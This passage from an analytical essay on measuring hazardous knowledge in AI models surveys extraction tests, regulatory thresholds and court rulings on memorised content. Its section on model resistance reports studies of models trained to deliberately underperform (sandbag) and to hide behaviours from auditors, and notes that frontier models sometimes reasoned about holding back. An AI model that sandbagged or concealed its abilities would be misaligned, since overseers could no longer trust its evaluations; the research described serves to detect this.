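Even a perfect calibration covers only facts stored in the same way as the planted ones. Deeb and Roger found that unlearning affected random birthdays they had taught by fine-tuning differently from facts learned in pretraining. The method of planting also made a large difference in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. With the best tool tested, an automated investigator identified the behaviour in 58% of attempts overall, and in more than 80% for models that had learned it from documents describing it. For models that had learned it from example conversations, the tool was only modestly better than ordinary chat, and most of that advantage disappeared when the models had also received the stronger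 of two kinds of training against confessing.

These are tendencies rather than facts, but the lesson for calibration is the same. An evaluator should plant facts in several ways, including during pretraining if possible, and report a separate miss rate for each. It should also include test models with no planted facts to measure false alarms.

### When the model itself resists

The discussion so far has assumed a model that does not tend to resist extraction. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to resist by deliberately underperforming on biosecurity or AI research tasks, so that reinforcement learning would have few good answers to reward. The models' scores on these tasks stayed low throughout reinforcement learning, while the models still did well on related tasks.

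Fine-tuning on examples of honest attempts worked better, quickly restoring the suppressed abilities. The researchers could also detect the resistance by monitoring the models' reasoning or actions, or by adding noise to the models' weights. The models resisted only because the researchers had trained them to. Leading models without such training sometimes reasoned about holding back when they had enough information about how they were being trained, but Jang and colleagues found little tendency to act on that reasoning.

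If a model resisted extraction of its own accord, a series of failed extractions would be weaker evidence than it looked. The same disposition could defeat prompting, repeated sampling and reinforcement learning, so three failures might prove little more than one. Planted facts would also be a poor guide, because a model that hides only what it has some reason to hide might reveal all 60 invented birthdays but none of its knowledge of virology.

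Evaluators would then have to rely more on extractors that don't need the model's cooperation, such as probes and fine-tuning on good demonstrations. But as Barnett and Thiergart point out, nobody can demonstrate how to find a kind of software flaw that no human knows about. A budget based on human attackers would also be the wrong limit for a model acting on its own, which might use knowledge that no evaluator had managed to extract.

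## Writing the definition into safety thresholds and law

Companies and regulators have to make decisions about models long before anyone could try every possible extractor. They usually use thresholds, which are rules that require some action once a model can do a certain thing. Several existing rules judge a model by what someone could get out of it, but none specifies every part of the working definition.

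### A definition that disregarded safeguards

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (October 2023) introduced the term "dual-use foundation model". To qualify, a model needed broad training data, a wide range of uses and at least tens of billions of weights. It also had to show "high levels of performance" at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, or be a model that "could be easily modified" to do so. One such task was substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Models met the definition "even if they are provided to end users with technical safeguards" against such uses.

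A model that refused every question about anthrax could therefore still qualify if a little fine-tuning made it answer. In terms of the working definition, the order let the extractor change the weights, but it used the word "easily" instead of setting a budget. Fine-tuning on 50 documents is presumably easy, but it is unclear whether OpenAI's hypothetical attacker, with millions of dollars for computing, also modifies a model "easily". The order didn't name a control model either, so it didn't separate bringing out an ability from teaching one. The size requirement would have excluded most of the models in unlearning research, which have seven or eight billion weights.

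Until officials set other criteria, the order's reporting duty used a simpler test based on training compute. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. His *Executive Order 14409*, signed on 2 June 2026, concerns cybersecurity and directs officials to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. Keeping the tests secret stops developers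 from training on the questions, but it also prevents outsiders from learning what access and budget the testers had.

### Elicitation duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. Providers can meet those duties by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) or in some other way. The code defines elicitation as technical work to systematically enhance a model's capabilities, so that evaluators can measure the full range "that can likely be attained". This is close to an extractor-based definition because it covers what someone could bring out of a model as well as what the model ordinarily shows.

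Companies that sign the code agree to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, with methods such as fine-tuning, prompt engineering and more computation per answer. It must at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the scenario being assessed. Evaluators should get access, where appropriate, to activations, raw output probabilities and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They should also get enough time, which the code suggests is at least 20 business days for most tests.

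The code mostly leaves the budget open, because the developer describes the scenario and so strongly influences how capable the imagined attacker is. The code is much more specific in its rules on protecting weights from theft, which describe outside attackers roughly as capable as ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. It gives no such description of the people whose elicitation efforts a developer has to match.

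The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared the published practices of eight developers with these duties. Its examples include weapons-related tests that gave a model five attempts per question. If a model has a 1% chance of producing a dangerous answer on each attempt, five attempts will produce one only about 5% of the time.

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and require corrective measures. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of the most capable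 models, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents and about reports that new models are getting harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

Running extractors takes far more people than asking questions. The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had called for 100 in the office's safety unit, in a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts and a scientific adviser on model testing, according to the European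 Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The signatories of an open letter that Uuk describes nevertheless object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to check.

### When weights contain personal data

Data protection authorities have faced a similar question about model weights. European data protection law doesn't apply to anonymous information, so whether it applies to a model trained on personal data depends on whether the model counts as anonymous. Ireland's regulator put this question to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national authorities.

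The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) holds that AI models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in the weights even though they contain no readable record of it. A model counts as anonymous only if two probabilities are insignificant: that someone extracts personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, and that someone obtains such data through queries, deliberately or by accident.

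The opinion limits the extractor to "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else. To decide what those are, authorities look at objective factors:

- the training data, the model and the training procedure;
- the context in which the developer releases or uses the model;
- other information that the person might have and that would help identify someone;
- the cost and time of getting that information;
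- the technology available at the time, and how it is developing.

These correspond quite well to access, advice and budget. Under the opinion, authorities should consider direct access to the model and may require different levels of testing for different releases. An unknown number of people can attack a published model with unknown methods, whereas only employees can attack an internal one.

The EDPB also recognises that a failed extraction is limited evidence, since passing tests against well-known attacks "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks". It deals with the remaining doubt by placing the burden of proof on the developer. An authority that can't confirm from the developer's documents that the measures to make a model anonymous were effective may conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. A rule on hazardous knowledge could do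 the same, but it would still need to specify how much evidence is enough.

The opinion has no explicit baseline. It treats inaccurate information that a model infers statistically as possible personal data, but a model might infer a person's nationality from their surname even if its training data contained nothing about them. A control model trained without that person's data would show how much of the answer came from that data. The opinion is also stricter than most tests of hazardous knowledge because it requires the probabilities to be insignificant for every individual, not just on average.

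### When weights contain song lyrics

Courts have had to decide whether weights can contain copies of copyrighted works. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) summarises a case in which GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians, sued OpenAI over lyrics by nine well-known German authors. GEMA argued that the models had memorised the lyrics, since the chatbot reproduced large parts of them word for word in response to simple questions. OpenAI replied that its models don't store particular texts, and that their weights reflect patterns learned from all the training data.

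The Munich court largely sided with GEMA on 11 November 2025. According to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the court found that the models contained the lyrics in reproducible form, even though the lyrics existed only as probability values spread over many weights. Another law firm, CMS, reports that it was enough for the model to be able to produce recognisable lyrics. Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* that the ruling treats memorisation in the model as a reproduction in its own right, separate from the text that users receive.

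This is an extractor-based test with a very weak extractor. The prompts were simple, so they can't have supplied much of the text. The court also had little need for a control model, because a model that hadn't been trained on a song's lyrics would almost never produce long stretches of them by chance.

A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached a different result in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty, a picture agency, argued that the image generator Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" of its photographs. The court disagreed because the model's weights did not store or reproduce the photographs. Getty had by then dropped its claims about training and the images users could generate, so the ruling on the weights did not depend on a test of what someone could extract. The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal that ruling.

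The Munich court asked whether the lyrics could be extracted from the model, while the London court asked whether the model's weights contained a copy of the photographs. Under an extraction test, both verdicts could be right if simple prompting reproduces the lyrics from one model but no comparable method reproduces the photographs from the other.

The Munich court applied its approach again on 31 July 2026, in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno. Tageblatt's *Gericht stärkt Urheberrechte gegen KI-Musikfirma Suno* (2026) identifies whether the AI stores the songs as a central question, and Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026) reports that Suno has to pay damages. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court reasoned that because people can get a song out of the model, the model copies it. It compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file,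 which keeps an imperfect version of a picture or recording.

The comparison also illustrates the baseline. An MP3 player turns a file of numbers into a song, but it works the same way with every file, so the song must come from the file. A prompt, unlike a player, can carry part of the answer.

The first Munich judgment was not final when it came out. Härting's *GEMA wins against OpenAI* reports that OpenAI announced an appeal, and calls it surprising that the court didn't refer the case to the European Court of Justice. Lawyers also disagree about the reasoning. Wyczik's *Lost in (incidental) memorization* argues that the court stretched the legal meaning of "reproduction" too far, while TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* finds parts of the judgment helpful and others unconvincing.

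Wyczik's objection has less force for hazardous knowledge. Applying a safety rule requires determining only whether people could extract the information and use it, not whether it is legally a copy. A paraphrase that no copyright court would recognise as a copy might be just as dangerous as the original.

### Thresholds set by companies and states

AI companies have written their own thresholds. OpenAI's "High" level in biology, which it applied to gpt-oss, depends on whether a model gives novices meaningful help. The 2025 version of the company's Preparedness Framework measures that help against the tools available in 2021. This sets the baseline before chatbots were in wide use, but there is still no specified margin by which a model must exceed it for the help to count as "meaningful".

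Anthropic has a lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons that already exist and a higher one for novel weapons. Its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgment but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

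The two thresholds differ mainly in the target relation. Experts can write an answer key for a known weapon, but none exists for a novel one, and testing whether a novel design works would mean building it. The distinction between known and novel weapons doesn't determine how much effort the extractor may use, what it is compared with, or how large a difference counts.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves most of these choices to developers. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish a framework explaining how they set and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, but the law doesn't specify the thresholds. One such risk is that a model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon and contributes to more than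 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident.

It does settle part of the baseline by excluding risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore rely on a textbook to claim this exclusion, but not on another company's chatbot.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, also uses training compute to decide which models it covers and relies on safety plans that developers write themselves. The future of both laws is uncertain. In June 2026, the law firm Pillsbury reported that a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws.

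None of these rules specifies access, budget, baseline and margin in full:

| Rule | Access | Budget | Baseline | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 US order | Changing the model allowed | "Easily" | None stated | "High levels of performance" |
| EU code | Up to activations and fine-tuning | That of relevant misusers | A safe reference model, for exemptions | Set by the developer |
| EDPB opinion | Queries and the model itself | Means "reasonably likely" | None stated | More than insignificant |
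| Munich ruling | Simple prompts | Hardly any | None needed | Recognisable lyrics |
| SB 53 | Set by the developer | Set by the developer | Public sources other than AI models | Set by the developer |
| OpenAI's "High" level | Not fixed by the wording | Not fixed by the wording | Tools available in 2021 | "Meaningful" help |

A vague word like "reasonably" can still apply as technology changes, while a numerical threshold may be out of date in a year. But two competent evaluators could apply most of these rules to the same model and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

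### A sample threshold

The example below is a rule with every parameter filled in. It would bar a developer from publishing a model's weights until the developer has shown that the model lacks hazardous knowledge of virology. The figures are illustrative, and no authority uses them.

| Parameter | Sample value |
|---|---|
| Target relation | 1,000 unpublished questions on solving problems in work with dangerous viruses; the graders don't know which model answered |
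| Access | The complete weights, including permission to fine-tune them |
| Budget | Ten specialists for three months and €1 million in total, of which up to €300,000 is for compute; failed attempts count |
| Advice | Published literature, excluding anything that directly answers the test questions |
| Baseline | The same extractor and budget with a control model of similar general ability that never trained on virology |
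| Margin | 15 percentage points of raw accuracy |
| Standard of proof | The 95% confidence interval for the margin must lie entirely below 15 points |
| Check on the extractor | It must recover at least 90% of a harmless skill that someone else has locked behind a password |

The €300,000 budget comes from the EU code's description of attackers who try to steal weights. At €3 per chip-hour, it buys 100,000 chip-hours. Each fine-tuning attack by O'Brien and colleagues took about 34 chip-hours, so the evaluator could afford nearly 3,000 attacks of that size. OpenAI assumed an attacker with an even larger budget.

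Suppose the best extractor scores 52% with the model under test and 40% with the control. The 12-point margin is below the limit, but with 1,000 questions per model, the confidence interval runs from about 8 to 16 points, and its upper end is above the limit. The developer therefore hasn't shown that the model lacks the knowledge and isn't allowed to publish. If a test with 4,000 questions gave the same scores, the interval would narrow to roughly 10 to 14 points and the model would pass. This standard of proof puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer, as the EDPB does, and gives it a reason to pay for a larger test.

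The margin of 15 is the least defensible number in the table. Nobody knows how much more likely an attack becomes with additional correct answers in virology, and trials with novices have so far given only wide ranges. A regulator would have to choose a figure and revise it as evidence came in. Because the margin is an average, the rule would also miss a model that knew only the ten most dangerous answers, which would add just one point to its score. A second condition could cover a short list of critical questions, each scored individually.

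#### The same weights, a later date

A model that passes this test can later fail it without changing. Suppose an extractor could reach the 15-point margin with 500,000 chip-hours, five times what the budget buys. If the price of compute halves every two years and better methods halve the amount needed every year, the cost of extraction falls by a factor of about 2.8 a year and would fit the budget after roughly 19 months.

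A model judged to possess hazardous knowledge can't later be judged to lack it as long as the control and the questions stay the same, because cheaper compute and better methods only add to the extractors an evaluator can afford.

The rule could require yearly retesting for a model on a company's own servers, but that doesn't help once the weights are published, because nobody can retrieve the copies. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had over three million downloads a month. They also note that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make this harder.

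A decision to publish should therefore be based on the budget that attackers will have in the future. Over five years, the assumed fall in prices alone would multiply the compute allowance by about 5.7, to €1.7 million at today's prices. Together, the fall in prices and the assumed improvement in methods would multiply it by 181, to €54 million. A test that large would be impractical, but an evaluator could run smaller ones and extrapolate. The larger allowance wouldn't automatically make every model fail, because the control model gets the same allowance.

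A regulator could instead define the budget in chip-hours, so that price changes would not affect the verdict. The rule would be more predictable, but as chip-hours became cheaper, real attackers would be able to afford many more of them than the budget allowed.

#### Comparing each release with the last

Developers may prefer to use the models that anyone can already download as the baseline, as OpenAI did when it tested gpt-oss. Small increases can then add up, as Wallace and colleagues warned. Suppose the best public model scores 30%, and a new model passes if it scores within 15 points of the best public model. Five companies then release models in turn that score 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%. All five pass because each is only 10 points better than the last, and the best public model ends up 50 points better than at the start. If the baseline stayed fixed at 30%, the second release would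 fail.

The EU code partly guards against this. A developer can skip external evaluation if its model is similarly safe or safer than a reference model. Among other requirements, the model's benchmark scores may exceed the reference's by only a negligible or minor amount. The reference must either have been on the market before the code was published or have gone through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result. A model that used the exemption to skip part of that assessment wouldn't automatically qualify as the next reference, which makes it harder for small increases to build up.

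A fixed baseline also has a drawback. Once several dangerous models are available, blocking another may penalize its developer without protecting anyone. The sample rule could use the fixed control to decide whether a model has the knowledge, and let the regulator consider what is already public when deciding what the developer must do. A developer could then argue for leniency, but couldn't claim that its model lacked the knowledge.

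#### Who runs the test, and who pays

Under the sample rule, more effort can raise the best margin an evaluator finds but never lower it. A developer that tests its own model therefore has a financial reason to stop early or assign the work to less skilled evaluators. Requiring it to spend €1 million doesn't solve the problem, because it could spend the money on ineffective testing.

The password check is meant to catch weak extractors, but it works only if someone other than the developer creates the lock. The EU code also generally requires independent external evaluations, except when the developer can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then account for the added uncertainty, but it still does all the testing itself.

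Regulators could run extractor tests, but not many. If each test took ten specialists three months, an office with 36 staff doing no other work could complete about 12 a year.

The cost would also fall unevenly. A €1 million test adds 1% to the expenses of a company that spent €100 million on training. The same test would cost a smaller firm five times the €200,000 it spent adapting someone else's model. Neither figure includes the control model. A public body could pay for a few control models and lend them to everyone. The EU code offers smaller firms modest help by letting them ask the AI Office for support with external evaluations.

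Firms that adapt an existing model could also be allowed to test only what they added, using the original model as the control. This would be much cheaper, but it would bring back the problem of small increases, because each adaptation in a chain could add 10 points. Exempting small firms would also leave a gap, since their weights are as easy to download as a large firm's.

### The case for counting training compute

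These difficulties make simpler triggers attractive. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in its strictest category if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can estimate that figure before training begins, and an auditor can check it against hardware records. Nobody has to write dangerous questions or decide how hard an attacker would try. A better prompt doesn't change the figure, and a developer can't lower it by testing badly.

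A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations per weight per token. The models trained by O'Brien and colleagues, with 6.9 billion weights and 550 billion tokens, therefore took about 2.3 × 10²² operations each, less than 1/400 of the EU threshold. The versions trained on filtered and unfiltered data took almost the same amount of compute, but the unfiltered version learned far more about dangerous biology. A compute threshold would classify both the same way, so developers would gain nothing under it by filtering their data.

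The threshold also needs updating. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter assumed that its duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. They warn in their statement that hundreds of models may pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years, many of them well behind the leading ones. They recommend raising the threshold, considering capability-based criteria, and giving providers a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption.

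Compute is therefore better for deciding which models to test than for deciding what they know. A large developer whose model exceeded the compute threshold could use an extraction test to argue for lighter duties, and a regulator with reason to worry about a smaller model could use the same test to bring it under the rules. Most models would never need the test, so the few qualified evaluators could focus on cases where the result matters.
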